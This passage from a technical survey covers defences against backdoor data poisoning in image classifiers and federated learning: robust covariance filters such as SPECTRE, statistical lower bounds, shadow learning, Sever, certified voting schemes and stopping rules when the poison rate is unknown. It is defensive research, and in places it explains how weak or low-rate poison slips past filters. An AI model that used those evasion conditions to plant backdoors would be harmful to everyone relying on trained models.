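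The fourth moment does reveal the direction, since it is 11.8 instead of 3. A defender who knew which direction to check could see this with a few hundred points. Checking every direction takes exponential time. Computing the matrix of all fourth moments is efficient, but that matrix is noisy. According to *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024), it can certify only that the fourth moments of n clean normal points are at most of order 1 + d²/n. For 5,000 points, d²/n is 0.6 in 55 dimensions, 2 in 100 and about 3,400 in 4,096.

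*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no efficient method can do much better. The result covers statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual data points. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function of one point, for example "1 if the first coordinate exceeds 3, otherwise 0", and receives the function's average over the distribution, to within a tolerance γ. About 1/γ² samples are enough to answer a query by averaging. The filters are algorithms of this kind because they work with means, covariances, fourth moments and the share of points in a tail.

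The proof uses distributions that are standard normal in all directions but one, as in the example. The hidden direction can be any of exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a query that is useful for one of them says almost nothing about the others. For any constant c between 0 and 1/6, and sufficiently large d, an algorithm that estimates every variance to within a factor of two must do one of two things:

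- make at least 2^(Ω(d^(c/3))) queries, where Ω hides a constant factor;
- ask for a tolerance finer than order d^(−(1 − 5c/2)), which takes about d^(2 − 5c) samples to provide.

For small c the second option needs nearly d² samples. The bound holds even in Huber's model, where the adversary can only add points.

This lower bound applies only to algorithms that use the points through averages, so it does not prove that efficient estimation from fewer than d² samples is impossible. Other algorithms sometimes do better than such bounds suggest. In the related problem of finding a sparse vector hidden in a random subspace, Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues note one exception to the expected limit for efficient algorithms. If the vector's entries are all −1, 0 or 1, a method based on integer lattices finds it in far larger subspaces.

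The bound also describes only how the number of queries grows, and it is too small to matter at the size of a real data set. With d = 4,096, c = 0.1 and the hidden constant set to 1, the minimum is 2.5 queries. The bound doesn't apply to every poison either, because the hard case requires an adversary who balances the moments along one direction almost perfectly. A group of images with a common trigger pixel may be much easier to find.

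For SPECTRE, then, order d² is a more useful guide to the sample size needed than d²/ε². Ignoring constants, 5,000 points are enough by this measure for about 70 dimensions, which is in the middle of the range where the defence worked.

### Newer algorithms for small poison rates

Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) also improved the efficient methods for small ε. To estimate every variance to within 10%, earlier polynomial-time algorithms needed on the order of εd² samples. The new algorithm needs slightly more than order ε²d² + d, which nearly matches the lower bounds. When ε is below 1/√d, it needs little more data than it would if the data were clean. In 4,096 dimensions, that threshold is 1.6%, or about 80 poisoned images among 5,000.

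A similar lower bound holds for estimating the mean in Mahalanobis distance, so a defender probably would not need fewer samples to estimate only the whitened mean instead of the covariance.

The algorithm is efficient only in theory. It solves a semidefinite program to search for an algebraic proof that no small group of points contributes too much variance. The number of unknowns is a power of the sample size, and the exponent grows as the sample size approaches the minimum. Even with an exponent of 4, 5,000 points would mean more than 10¹⁴ unknowns.

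Missing entries seem to create an even larger gap than outliers. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) shows that a polynomial-time estimator can reach relative error ρ in every direction with roughly d^(1/ρ) samples (d⁴ at ρ = 0.25), and that statistical query algorithms need nearly as many.

### Effective rank

Network representations vary much more in some directions than in others, which suggests that the nominal dimension overstates how many examples are needed. The effective rank of a covariance matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest one, accounts for this unevenness. Minsker and Wang (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices*, give the example of a distribution with variance 1 in one direction and 1/d in each of the others. Its covariance matrix has rank d but an effective rank just under 2.

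For n clean sub-Gaussian examples with effective rank r, the error of the ordinary covariance in any direction is at most of order √(r/n) times the largest variance, if n is at least r. This bound does not depend directly on the dimension d. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2022), in *Covariance Estimation*, proved similar dimension-free bounds for data with heavy tails and adversarial corruption. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) gives a bound for Gaussian data that no estimator can improve by more than a constant factor.

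These results establish how accurate an estimate from the data can be, but computing an estimate that accurate may take unreasonably long. The 2023 paper shows how to compute one auxiliary matrix efficiently once the sample is of order d. But for normal data the smallest possible error from corruption is of order ε, and the 2016 lower bounds imply that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm achieves that error under full ε-corruption.

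Minsker and Wang's estimator is practical to compute. It fits a matrix to the products of differences between pairs of points, limits the influence of pairs that fit badly, and adds a penalty that favours low-rank matrices. It also adapts to an unknown poison rate, but its error from outliers is larger, of order ε(r + log n) times the largest variance. With r = 2, n = 5,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about half the largest variance.

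These bounds are of little use for whitening because they measure error relative to the largest variance. If the variance in the i-th direction is 1/i², the effective rank is at most 1.64, and 5,000 clean points give an error bound of about 0.018, ignoring constants. That is small compared with the variance in the first direction, but it is 45 times the variance in the fiftieth, where a weak poison may lie. Bounding the relative error in every direction is equivalent to bounding the error for whitened data, whose effective rank is again d.

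### Projection, shrinkage and pooling

Since the number of examples is fixed, a defender has to estimate fewer quantities. SPECTRE does this by keeping only the k directions of largest variance, which can discard the signal of a weak poison. In the town example, the shift raised the north–south variance to 7.84. With many more dimensions, SPECTRE would keep that direction only if fewer than k clean directions had a larger variance. A larger k can instead make the robust estimate fail, and Hayase and colleagues saw a complete failure at k = 60.

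Shrinkage keeps every direction but pulls the estimated variances towards a common value. This stops whitening from magnifying directions whose variance would otherwise be estimated near zero, but it also makes poison in low-variance directions harder to detect. In the town example, the clean variances are 100 and 1. Replacing each with 90% of itself plus 10% of their average, 50.5, raises the north–south value to 5.95. After whitening with these values, the poisoned group 12 km north still produces the largest variance, 1.32 against 1.05 from east to west. For a group less than about 10.5 km north, the top eigenvector points east again, and the score fails as it did without whitening. Minsker and Wang's penalty can set small eigenvalues to exactly zero, in which case the inverse square root needed for whitening does not exist.

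The defender can enlarge the sample by pooling the labels, which means subtracting each label's mean and estimating one covariance from all ten. This gives 50,000 points instead of 5,000, which allows about three times as many dimensions for the same error. Pooling also dilutes the poison, since 250 poisoned images are only 0.5% of the total. The case for pooling is stronger for CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per label.

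Pooling assumes that all labels have the same covariance. Suppose the target label has variance 1 in the direction of the shift and the other nine labels have variance 10. The pooled variance is about 9.1, so after whitening the target label's total variance in that direction is 7.84/9.1 = 0.86, which no longer reveals the shift of twelve standard deviations. In a direction where the target label has variance 10 and the others have variance 1, whitening leaves its clean images with a variance of 5.3, and the filter would start deleting them. A defender could pool only labels with similar covariances, but would have to judge the similarity from the same small, possibly poisoned samples.

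### Tests with as few points as dimensions

When a sample is too small for the theorems about robust estimators to apply, how the estimators behave is partly an empirical question. Anderson and Phillips (2025) studied this for the mean in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. Their standard setting has 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% of the points corrupted, and they average each result over five runs. They compare every estimate with the mean of the clean points, a realistic target for any method that removes outliers.

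In one synthetic test, the clean points are normal with identity covariance. The bad points form a tight cluster √d from the true mean, the same distance as the clean points.

The published versions of the eigenvector filter and QUE filtering both deleted nearly all the points when the data had as many dimensions as points. Their code stops removing points when the top eigenvalue of the covariance falls to 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 at ε = 0.1. Even clean data have a top eigenvalue of about 4 in this setting, so the eigenvalue never fell to the threshold.

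Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which is about 6 in the standard setting. Clean normal data almost never exceed it. The table gives the distance from the true mean in a simple test with corrupted normal data in 500 dimensions.

| Method | 500 points | 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvector filter, old threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
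| Eigenvector filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| QUE filter, old threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| QUE filter, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Lai and colleagues' method | 1.14 | 1.76 |

The average of the clean points alone has an expected error of about √(500/450) = 1.05 in the larger sample and √(500/180) = 1.67 in the smaller one. The corrected filters matched this error, and each took less than a second. When the adversary deleted clean points instead of adding bad ones, no method did better than the plain average.

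A filter can produce a mean estimate as good as the clean mean and still leave poison in the data. In the standard setting, suppose the bad points are distributed like clean ones but all shifted by 4 in the same direction. They add 1.44 to the variance along that direction, which is too little to raise the top eigenvalue above 6, so the filter removes no points. The mean moves by only 0.4, which is less than the sampling noise.

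For real data, Anderson and Phillips used embeddings, the vectors that a trained network assigns to words or images. They had ChatGPT-4o write 400 sentences using "field" to mean farmland and 400 using it to mean an area of study, then recorded the word's vector, which had 384 to 768 dimensions, from each of four language models. Each sample of 400 vectors mixed the two senses, with the second serving as corruption and making up as much as 45% of the sample. The covariance was unknown, so for the two filters they rescaled the data to an average variance of 1. They also stopped the QUE filter once it had removed more than twice the expected share of bad points.

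With these changes, the QUE filter was almost as accurate as the clean mean in all four models. The eigenvector filter did far worse than the plain average, even when all the sentences used the same sense. Rescaling by the average variance doesn't remove the differences between directions. The town's variances would become 1.98 and 0.02, and a filter designed for a variance of 1 in every direction would treat the east–west spread as corruption. Without its early stop, the QUE filter's accuracy also fell well below that of the clean mean.

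Results were similar for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 2,048 dimensions, mostly cats with some dogs as corruption. The QUE filter nearly matched the clean mean, and the eigenvector filter again did badly. Even when the sample was much larger than the dimension, only the QUE filter and a median of group averages clearly improved on the plain average.

QUE did not perform best in every test. When the clean data were a mixture of three normal clusters, it had irregular patches of high error, and Anderson and Phillips suspect that some of the other filters removed a whole clean cluster at high corruption rates. A label that contains several distinct kinds of image could pose the same problem.

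Anderson and Phillips tried a robust estimate of the total variance from Lai and colleagues' method. Under difficult noise the estimate was often much too low, and both filters then failed. They consider underestimates potentially more harmful than overestimates, because with an underestimate even the clean data exceed the threshold and the filter keeps pruning.

They left robust covariance estimation with small samples to future work, since treating it as a mean problem in about d²/2 dimensions makes the shortage of data much worse. SPECTRE's covariance filter applies the same type of stopping rule as the two that failed, but to fourth moments. By analogy, its threshold would need an allowance for noise of order d²/n, which is already 2 for 5,000 images in 100 dimensions.

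## What an error bound implies for the removal of poisoned examples

Accurate estimates of the mean and covariance do not guarantee that a filter removes most of the poisoned examples, or that a network retrained on the remaining examples is free of the backdoor.

Suppose the clean representations under a label have variance 1 in every direction after whitening, and 250 poisoned images, 5% of the total, are all shifted by 1.7 in the same direction. They move the mean by 0.085 and raise the variance in that direction by 0.14. For normal data, with all constants set to 1, the guarantees allow errors of 0.09 in the mean and 0.15 in the variance. A filter may therefore stop without deleting anything, and its estimates are still within the guaranteed error. But the network is then retrained on the images, including all 250 that carry the trigger.

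A filter can remove most of the poisoned examples and still leave the network unsafe. SPECTRE removed 374 of 500 poisoned airplane images, but much of the backdoor survived. A few remaining images can be harmless, though, as in the attacks with only 15 poisoned images.

### From estimation error to removal

Bounding how much poison the filter misses requires three further conditions. The clean and poisoned means must be a minimum Mahalanobis distance |δ| apart, the tails of both groups must be limited, and the covariance error must be small compared with the variance the poison adds.

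Let η be the covariance error, so that whitening with the estimated covariance gives clean points a variance between 1 − η and 1 + η in every direction. Let the poisoned points have at most ξ times the clean variance in every direction. The filter finds the top eigenvector v of the whitened data and deletes every point more than t along v from the estimated clean mean, which is off by at most m.

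1. Whitening with the estimate can shrink the shift, but the squared distance between the two means is still at least (1 − η)|δ|².
2. The top eigenvector may turn away from the shift, because errors in the covariance make some clean directions look wider than others. The variance along v must be at least as large as the variance along the shift. It follows that the two means are at least D apart along v, where D² = (1 − η)|δ|² − 2η/ε − ξ(1 + η)/(1 − ε).
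3. Let Q(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution above z. If the clean points are normal, the filter wrongly deletes at most a share 2Q((t − m)/√(1 + η)) of them.
4. If the poisoned points are normal too, the filter misses at most a share Q((D − m − t)/√(ξ(1 + η))) of them.

D is 4.9 for 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned images with |δ| = 6, ξ = 0.5, η = 0.15, m = 0.1 and t = 3. On average, the filter then misses at most about two poisoned images and deletes at most about 33 clean ones.

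The result depends heavily, and equally, on the tails and the covariance error. If the defender knows only the variances, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the same filter misses at most 44 poisoned images and deletes at most 650 clean ones. Doubling η to 0.3 raises the bound on missed images from 2 to 73, even with normal tails. A rarer poison adds less variance, so finding it requires a more accurate covariance estimate. At a poison rate of 1%, the original η of 0.15 reduces D almost to zero, because the term 2η/ε grows from 6 to 30.

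### The theorem behind shadow learning

The theorem of Wang and colleagues described earlier gives a bound of this kind for SPECTRE. They present it as the first theoretical justification for defences based on robust covariance estimation. For normal representations with ξ below 1 and a large enough |δ|, the filter reduces the poison rate from ε to order ε³.

1. With enough data, the robust covariance has an error of order ε log(1/ε). The term 2η/ε above is then of order log(1/ε), so |δ|² must be at least of that order.
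2. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far a small change to a matrix can turn its eigenvectors, shows that the top eigenvector points nearly along the shift. The squared sine of the angle between them is at most of order (log(1/ε) + ξ)²/|δ|⁴.
3. Because SPECTRE deletes more points than are poisoned, its cut-off must lie within the clean tail. At ε = 0.05 it is at most about 2.2 clean standard deviations from the mean, ignoring estimation errors.
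4. The normal tail of the poisoned group then bounds the number of points that fall short of the cut-off.

At ε = 0.05, ε³ is 0.0125%, or one image in 8,000 if the constant is 1. The filter also deletes clean points, at most about twice the number of poisoned points. The theorem's guarantee holds with 90% probability.

The proof's assumptions differ from how people run SPECTRE in practice. It uses the spectral score instead of the QUE score with α = 4, although the spectral score did much worse in one of Hayase and colleagues' tests. It also assumes the weaker adversary of Huber's mixture model. The required sample size is on the order of d²/ε³, or about eight million points for 32 dimensions and 5% poison, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues filtered 50 clients at a time.

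### Early stopping and the federated tests

In these federated-learning experiments, clients train on their own data over many rounds, and a server combines their updates without seeing the data. Even a good filter misses a few malicious clients, and the model keeps learning from them in every round, which Wang and colleagues call backdoor leakage. With 3% malicious clients and 12,000 rounds of training on the handwritten digits in the EMNIST dataset, the attack success rate approached 100% under every existing defence they tested, including SPECTRE.

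Stopping training early helps if the model learns the ordinary task before the backdoor. With 3% malicious clients, accuracy on EMNIST reached 99% while the attack success rate was still at most 1%, but with 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. The filter therefore has to reduce the malicious share before early stopping can work.

A corollary supports this for a two-layer network. It assumes that the clean inputs form tight clusters with one label each, and that the trigger is too small to move an input into another cluster. If the poisoned share is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), where L is the number of labels (2.8% for ten labels), a network trained for a suitable number of steps gives the correct label with high probability, whether or not the input carries the trigger. The guarantee applies to the backdoor itself, but its assumptions are far from the deep networks in the experiments.

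Wang and colleagues propose shadow learning, a defence that uses two models. The first trains continuously on all clients and may contain the backdoor. Whenever it predicts the adversary's target label, the second model makes the final prediction. The second model starts from random weights, trains only on clients that pass SPECTRE's filter, and stops training early. The table gives attack success rates for two proportions of malicious clients per round.

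| Data set | SPECTRE alone, 15% | Shadow learning, 15% | SPECTRE alone, 45% | Shadow learning, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 99.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 1.4% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 7.7% | 84.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.2% | 7.2% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

In these tests the server knew the target label, and each client held a random share of the data. On EMNIST data divided by writer, a variant in which clients report only one average over all labels failed, with attack success rates of 57% to 74%. Shadow learning also became weaker when clean clients had fewer images of the target label and malicious clients kept all of theirs. When 15% of clients were malicious, the attack success rate was 14.7% if poisoned images made up 26% of that label, and 74.6% if they made up 64%. Stopping earlier reduced the 74.6% rate to 33.8% and lowered accuracy by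 about one percentage point.

### A certified detector

Lin and colleagues offer detection guarantees that do not involve covariance. Their detector, RPP, trains a network on the suspect data, adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The probabilities change less for poisoned images because the trigger usually still works despite the noise. RPP flags an image if its change is smaller than about 95% of those in a small calibration set of images known to be clean.

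One theorem limits the false positive rate to the chosen error rate plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration set. For an error rate of 5% and 100 calibration images, the limit is 6%. In tests with these settings, however, the false positive rate reached 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 29.6% on CIFAR-10. The proof requires clean training images to behave like the calibration images. They may not, because the network's predictions may be steadier for images it was trained on.

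A second theorem states that RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if the trigger's size is at least

σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here σ is the noise level, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, p is the probability of the target label for the triggered image, and ζ bounds how much noise changes its predictions. q is any upper bound on the probability that the image without the trigger receives the target label under noise. The size requirement cannot be right as stated, because a value of q close to 1 is always a valid upper bound and makes the required size negative, which would guarantee that every poisoned image is caught. Yet RPP found only 46.5% of them in one test with weak BadNets triggers on highly imbalanced data. The method addresses backdoors directly, but the evidence that it detects them is experimental, and neither theorem covers the retrained network.

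### Sever and the loss on clean data

Another approach is to bound the trained model's errors and accept that some poison may remain. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the mean filter to gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss changes with the model's weights, and the example influences training only through this gradient.

1. Train the model on the suspect data.
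2. Compute the gradient of every example at the trained weights.
3. Compute the spectral score of each gradient.
4. If the average score is too large, delete high-scoring examples and return to step 1.

When training has converged, the gradients average to zero. If the clean gradients have a nonzero average g, the poisoned gradients must cancel it, so they average −(1 − ε)g/ε. The two groups' means differ by g/ε, and by the identity behind the mean filter, this difference adds (1 − ε)|g|²/ε to the variance. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and the filter finds no large excess variance, |g| is at most of order σ√ε.

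The theorem therefore guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that the final weights are nearly a critical point of the true clean loss, meaning that no small change to the weights lowers that loss at a rate above order σ√ε, whatever the dimension. For a convex loss, if the permitted weights lie within a radius r, the clean loss exceeds its minimum by at most order σ√ε·r. For a deep network, however, a critical point may still be a poor solution.

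Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron spam data with attacks by Koh and colleagues. With poisoned emails equal to 1% of the clean ones, Sever's highest test error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters and 3% without poison. At 3% poison, Sever's highest error rose to 13.5%. Some poisoned emails were at first classified correctly and had zero gradients, so Sever could detect them only after deleting others. A third round of filtering lowered the error to at most 7.4% in the six attacks that had caused this problem. In a regression task that predicts the activity of drug compounds, 10% outliers raised the mean squared error from 1.23 to 1.42 with Sever, and to between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other methods.

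Sever's guarantee does not cover backdoors. In the earlier example of a trigger coordinate, the classifiers with and without the backdoor have the same loss and gradients on clean data, so both can satisfy the theorem. Poisoned images may also be hard to find from their gradients, because a network that has learned the trigger fits these images well, which makes their gradients small.

### Groups that do not help each other

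Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, start from the observation that training on poisoned images should not improve accuracy on clean ones, or vice versa. They define the self-expansion error of a set as the error on the whole set after training on a random part of it, typically a quarter or a half, averaged over the random choices. A second set is incompatible with the first if adding it to the pool of training examples does not reduce the error on the first.

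Suppose every subset of the clean data is incompatible with every subset of the poisoned data, and the reverse. The error of a mixed set is a weighted average of the errors on its clean and poisoned parts. Removing one part does not increase the error on the other, so at least one part alone has an error no higher than the mixture's. The smallest set with the lowest possible self-expansion error is therefore entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A defender could remove such sets one at a time until no data is left, train a model on each set, and let the models vote on which sets are clean. The vote works if clean data make up the majority and models trained on clean sets do better than guessing on other clean sets but not on poisoned ones.

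This guarantee covers backdoors whenever the incompatibility holds, but Jin and colleagues prove the incompatibility only for a specially constructed attack on a linear classifier. Finding the best set exactly is infeasible, so their algorithm alternates between training on part of the current set and keeping the examples with the lowest loss. The theorem does not cover this approximation. In tests on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 settings.

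### Limiting the effect of poison without finding it

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes a defense that trains thousands of models, each on a small random sample of the training set with random noise added, and takes a vote. It does not try to identify poisoned examples. The adversary may change a limited number of training images, and also the test image, by a limited distance. If these changes can alter the distribution of the noisy samples only slightly, as measured by an f-divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), they can change only a few votes.

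Suppose each model trains on 20 images and 1% of the training set is poisoned. About 18% of the models then train on at least one poisoned image, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 18 percentage points, and a 70 to 30 majority is safe. Now suppose we add noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and the adversary changes each poisoned image by a distance of at most σ. Total variation, the simplest f-divergence, then limits the change in vote share to 7 points. In a backdoor attack, the adversary also puts a trigger on the test image, which every model classifies. If the trigger changes the test image by a distance of σ, the limit rises to 41 points, and the winning label needs about 91% of the vote to be safe. Rose and Oprea obtain tighter certificates from other divergences.

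These certificates cover backdoors. On MNIST-1-7, with changes to training and test images limited to a distance of 1, the method correctly classified and certified over 45% of test images at a poison rate of 2%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 can turn one black pixel white. An earlier method that adds noise without drawing samples certified almost nothing beyond a poison rate of 0.5%. The adversary in this test left the training labels correct, so the result does not apply to planes relabelled as birds. The framework can also randomise labels, but this improved on plain sampling only for tasks with two labels in tests of attacks that change both images and labels. The MNIST experiments required 10,000 models.

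The noise has to be added before training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that adding noise only to the inputs of a finished model does not help, because an adversary can plant wrong answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input. They instead query the suspect model at random points that look like ordinary data and combine its answers. For example, a faulty program for modular addition can compute x + y as (x + u) + (y − u) with a random u, and a majority vote over many choices of u corrects rare errors. Their method removes backdoors without detecting them and requires no assumption about how the adversary built the model, but the true labels must closely follow a known type of rule, such as a linear function or a low-degree polynomial.

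## Filtering when the poison rate is unknown

Most of the filters described so far need the poison rate ε or an upper bound on it, and a defender rarely knows either. Hayase and colleagues gave SPECTRE the true number of poisoned images when they tested it.

### Where the rate enters

Hayase and colleagues use ε in three parts of the defence.

- **The estimator.** The mean filter stops deleting points when the excess variance falls to a constant times ε log(1/ε). The covariance filter has a similar threshold for fourth moments.
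- **The deletion.** SPECTRE deletes the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores.
- **The choice of label.** SPECTRE repeats both steps for every label and every candidate number of dimensions, so a wrong rate affects all the scores it compares.

The mean filter's stopping threshold for the top eigenvalue, given earlier as 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), is 1.45 for an assumed poison rate of 5%. If the true rate is 1%, a poisoned group less than 6.7 standard deviations from the clean mean adds too little variance to exceed this threshold. Assuming the correct rate of 1% lowers the threshold to 1.14 and the distance to 3.7. But sampling noise alone gives 5,000 clean points in 50 dimensions a top eigenvalue of about 1.21, so the filter would start deleting clean points. The estimator's threshold matters less for SPECTRE, which afterwards deletes points by rank, regardless of which points the estimator removed.

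### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose a label has 5,000 examples in total and the defender assumes 5% are poisoned. The rule deletes 1.5 × 250 = 375 examples. The table shows the outcome if every poisoned example scores higher than every clean one.

| True rate | Poisoned examples | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 375 (7.5%) |
| 1% | 50 | 0 | 325 (6.6%) |
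| 5% | 250 | 0 | 125 (2.6%) |
| 10% | 500 | 125 | 0 |

Overestimating the poison rate discards clean data, and underestimating it can leave the backdoor in place. In the last row, 125 of the 4,625 remaining examples (2.7%) are poisoned. In SPECTRE's tests, with 125 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, the backdoor succeeded 62.7% of the time with a one-pixel trigger and 91.2% with a wave pattern.

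A defender could assume 20% to be safe, but would then delete 1,500 of the 5,000 examples, starting with the most unusual. The defender could also filter, retrain and filter again. In the last row, a second pass at 5% would delete 347 examples, enough to include the remaining 125 poisoned ones. However, each pass requires another training run, and the defender still has to decide when to stop.

In the sensitivity test mentioned earlier, SPECTRE removed hardly any more poison with 2εn deletions than with εn, so the extra deletions were mostly clean images. But the test varied only the number of deletions and still gave the estimator the true ε, so it does not show how SPECTRE performs when both steps use a wrong guess for ε.

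### A label selector that always finds a label

SPECTRE always selects one label, even if all the data are clean. Hayase and colleagues do not report running it on clean data. A defender could set a minimum average score below which SPECTRE deletes nothing, but the right minimum depends on the assumed poison rate.

In the earlier example of a clean label in 50 dimensions, the average score of 1.24 was for an assumed poison rate of 5%. The average would be 1.06 at 1% and 1.49 at 10%. A threshold high enough to spare clean labels could therefore miss a weak attack, such as the one with 31 poisoned images, where the attacked label scored at most about 1.6.

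### Removing the rate from an estimator

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to convert any estimator that needs a tight upper bound on the corruption level into one that works without one.

The user enters a distance β, and the tracker returns a point. If the item is inside a search area, the point is within β of it. Otherwise the point can be anywhere. The area grows with β, but the user does not know how far it extends. Given the points the tracker returns for all values of β, how close can the user get to the item?

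In the statistical version, β is the assumed rate, the item is the true mean, and the tracker's answer is the estimate x_β. If the true rate is at most β, the estimate's error is at most f(β), where f is a known function that never decreases. If the true rate is higher, the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. The procedure has three steps.

1. Choose candidate rates by starting at the highest rate the estimator can tolerate and repeatedly dividing by a fixed factor, such as 1.1.
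2. Run the estimator once for each candidate.
3. Return the estimate from the smallest candidate β whose estimate lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate from every larger candidate β′.

The error is at most 3f(α), where α is the smallest candidate that is at least as large as the true rate. For every candidate β ≥ α, the estimate is within f(β) of the true mean. By the triangle inequality, α passes the test in step 3, so the chosen candidate β̂ is no larger than α. Because β̂ passed the test against α, their estimates are at most f(β̂) + f(α) ≤ 2f(α) apart. The estimate from α is at most f(α) from the true mean, so the estimate from β̂ is at most 3f(α) from it.

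For example, take f(β) = β√(log(1/β)), with the constant set to 1. Suppose the estimates of a one-dimensional mean are 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.30 for assumed rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The 2.5% and 5% estimates differ by 0.28, which is more than f(2.5%) + f(5%) = 0.13, so the procedure rejects 2.5%. The 5% estimate is within the allowed distance of the 10% and 20% estimates, so the procedure returns 0.02. If the true rate is 4%, the error is at most 3f(5%) = 0.26.

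Jain and colleagues also give a version with a factor of 2 instead of 3, and prove that no method can achieve a smaller factor. This version looks for a point that, for every candidate rate β at or above some candidate, lies within f(β) of the estimate for β. Such a point can be hard to compute in many dimensions. The simpler factor-3 version needs only the distances between pairs of estimates. If each candidate rate is 1.1 times the next, covering the range from 40% to 1% takes about 40 runs.

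The defender must still know the error function f, including its constants, but the theorems about the filters give only the order of the error. f must also include sampling noise. The test can reject good estimates if f is too small and accept bad ones if it is too large. For random graphs, where f depends on an unknown connection probability, Jain and colleagues first estimate that probability roughly by assuming the highest tolerable corruption.

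### Why the number of poisoned points stays unknown

The proof shows only that the chosen candidate β̂ is no larger than α, so β̂ can be far below the true poison rate and is not an estimate of it. Suppose 250 of 5,000 points are poisoned, half shifted by 10 in one direction and half by 10 in the opposite direction. The mean is the same whether an estimator removes all of them, none, or equal numbers from both sides. All the candidates then agree, and the procedure picks the smallest, say 1.25%. The estimated mean is accurate, but a filter that uses 1.25% as the poison rate deletes only 94 points and leaves at least 156 poisoned ones.

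No procedure can determine the poison rate from the data alone. If 5% of the pictures with a given label have the same grey pixel, an adversary may have altered them, or they may come from a camera with a faulty sensor. Formally, any contaminated distribution could also be a clean distribution with a poison rate of zero.

Jain and colleagues use this ambiguity to prove a limit on estimation when both the poison rate and the clean variance are unknown. Suppose 90% of a sample lies at 0 and 10% at 21. The sample could be entirely clean, with a mean of 2.1. It could also come from a population that lies entirely at 0, with the points at 21 planted. An error bound proportional to σ√ε would be zero in both cases, because the poison rate ε is zero in the first and the clean variance σ² is zero in the second. No estimate can meet that bound in both cases, even with an extra error of 1 allowed, because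 none is within 1 of both 0 and 2.1.

In one dimension, a defender can filter the data using a tight bound on either the poison rate or the clean data's variance. A bound on the rate tells the defender what share of points to trim from each end. With a bound on the variance instead, the defender can keep deleting the point furthest from the mean until the remaining variance is plausible.

Even someone who knows the clean distribution exactly can determine only a lower limit on the poison rate. Suppose clean data are standard normal and 5% of points are poisoned, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and twice the standard deviation. At every value, the wider distribution has at least half the density of the clean one. The same data could therefore consist of 97.5% clean points and 2.5% poisoned points from a different distribution.

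### Practical stopping rules

Every practical rule replaces the rate with an assumption about the clean data.

The first option is to delete high-scoring points until the largest variance in any direction falls to the level expected for clean data. Anderson and Phillips's corrected threshold for small samples sets this level without using the poison rate. For 5,000 whitened points in 50 dimensions, the threshold is 1.54. A poisoned group with 5% of the data pushes the variance above it if the group is at least 3.4 standard deviations from the clean mean, but a group with 1% has to be 7.4 away. The rule requires the clean covariance, and the usual robust estimate of it depends on an assumed poison rate.

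*Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization* (2020) turns the same idea into an optimisation problem, finding the smallest set of points to mark as outliers under an assumed bound on the clean variance. Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli's later method, in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021), does not need the true poison rate, and they claim its error is of the best possible order. When Anderson and Phillips ran a version of it on 500 points in 500 dimensions, it was slightly less accurate than their QUE filter and took about 20 minutes, compared with less than a second for QUE.

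A defender could also sort the scores and cut at a large gap. Suppose 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned points are normal with variance 1 along the direction that separates the two groups. The clean points reach about 3.8 from their mean. If the poisoned group is centred 12 from that mean, its nearest points are at about 9, and the gap is obvious. If it is centred at 6, its nearest points are at about 3.2 and there is no gap, although a cut-off would still separate nearly all the points. Clean data with heavy tails can also have gaps, so this rule can delete clean points even when there is no poison.

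Even when the scores show no clear gap, a defender can compare them with a null distribution, the distribution expected without poison. Among 5,000 normally distributed points, about 13 lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. If 263 do, that is about 250 more than expected. The result depends on the assumed tail. If the clean data follow a Laplace distribution, about 72 points lie that far out, and a defender who assumed a normal distribution would infer almost 60 poisoned examples where there are none.

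The mean filter relies on this kind of comparison, so Anderson and Phillips tested how large an excess should trigger deletion. When they set the threshold for the observed tail at only 0.5 or 1 times the normal share, the filter marked every point as an outlier, and their program fell back on the plain average. They settled on a factor of 5.

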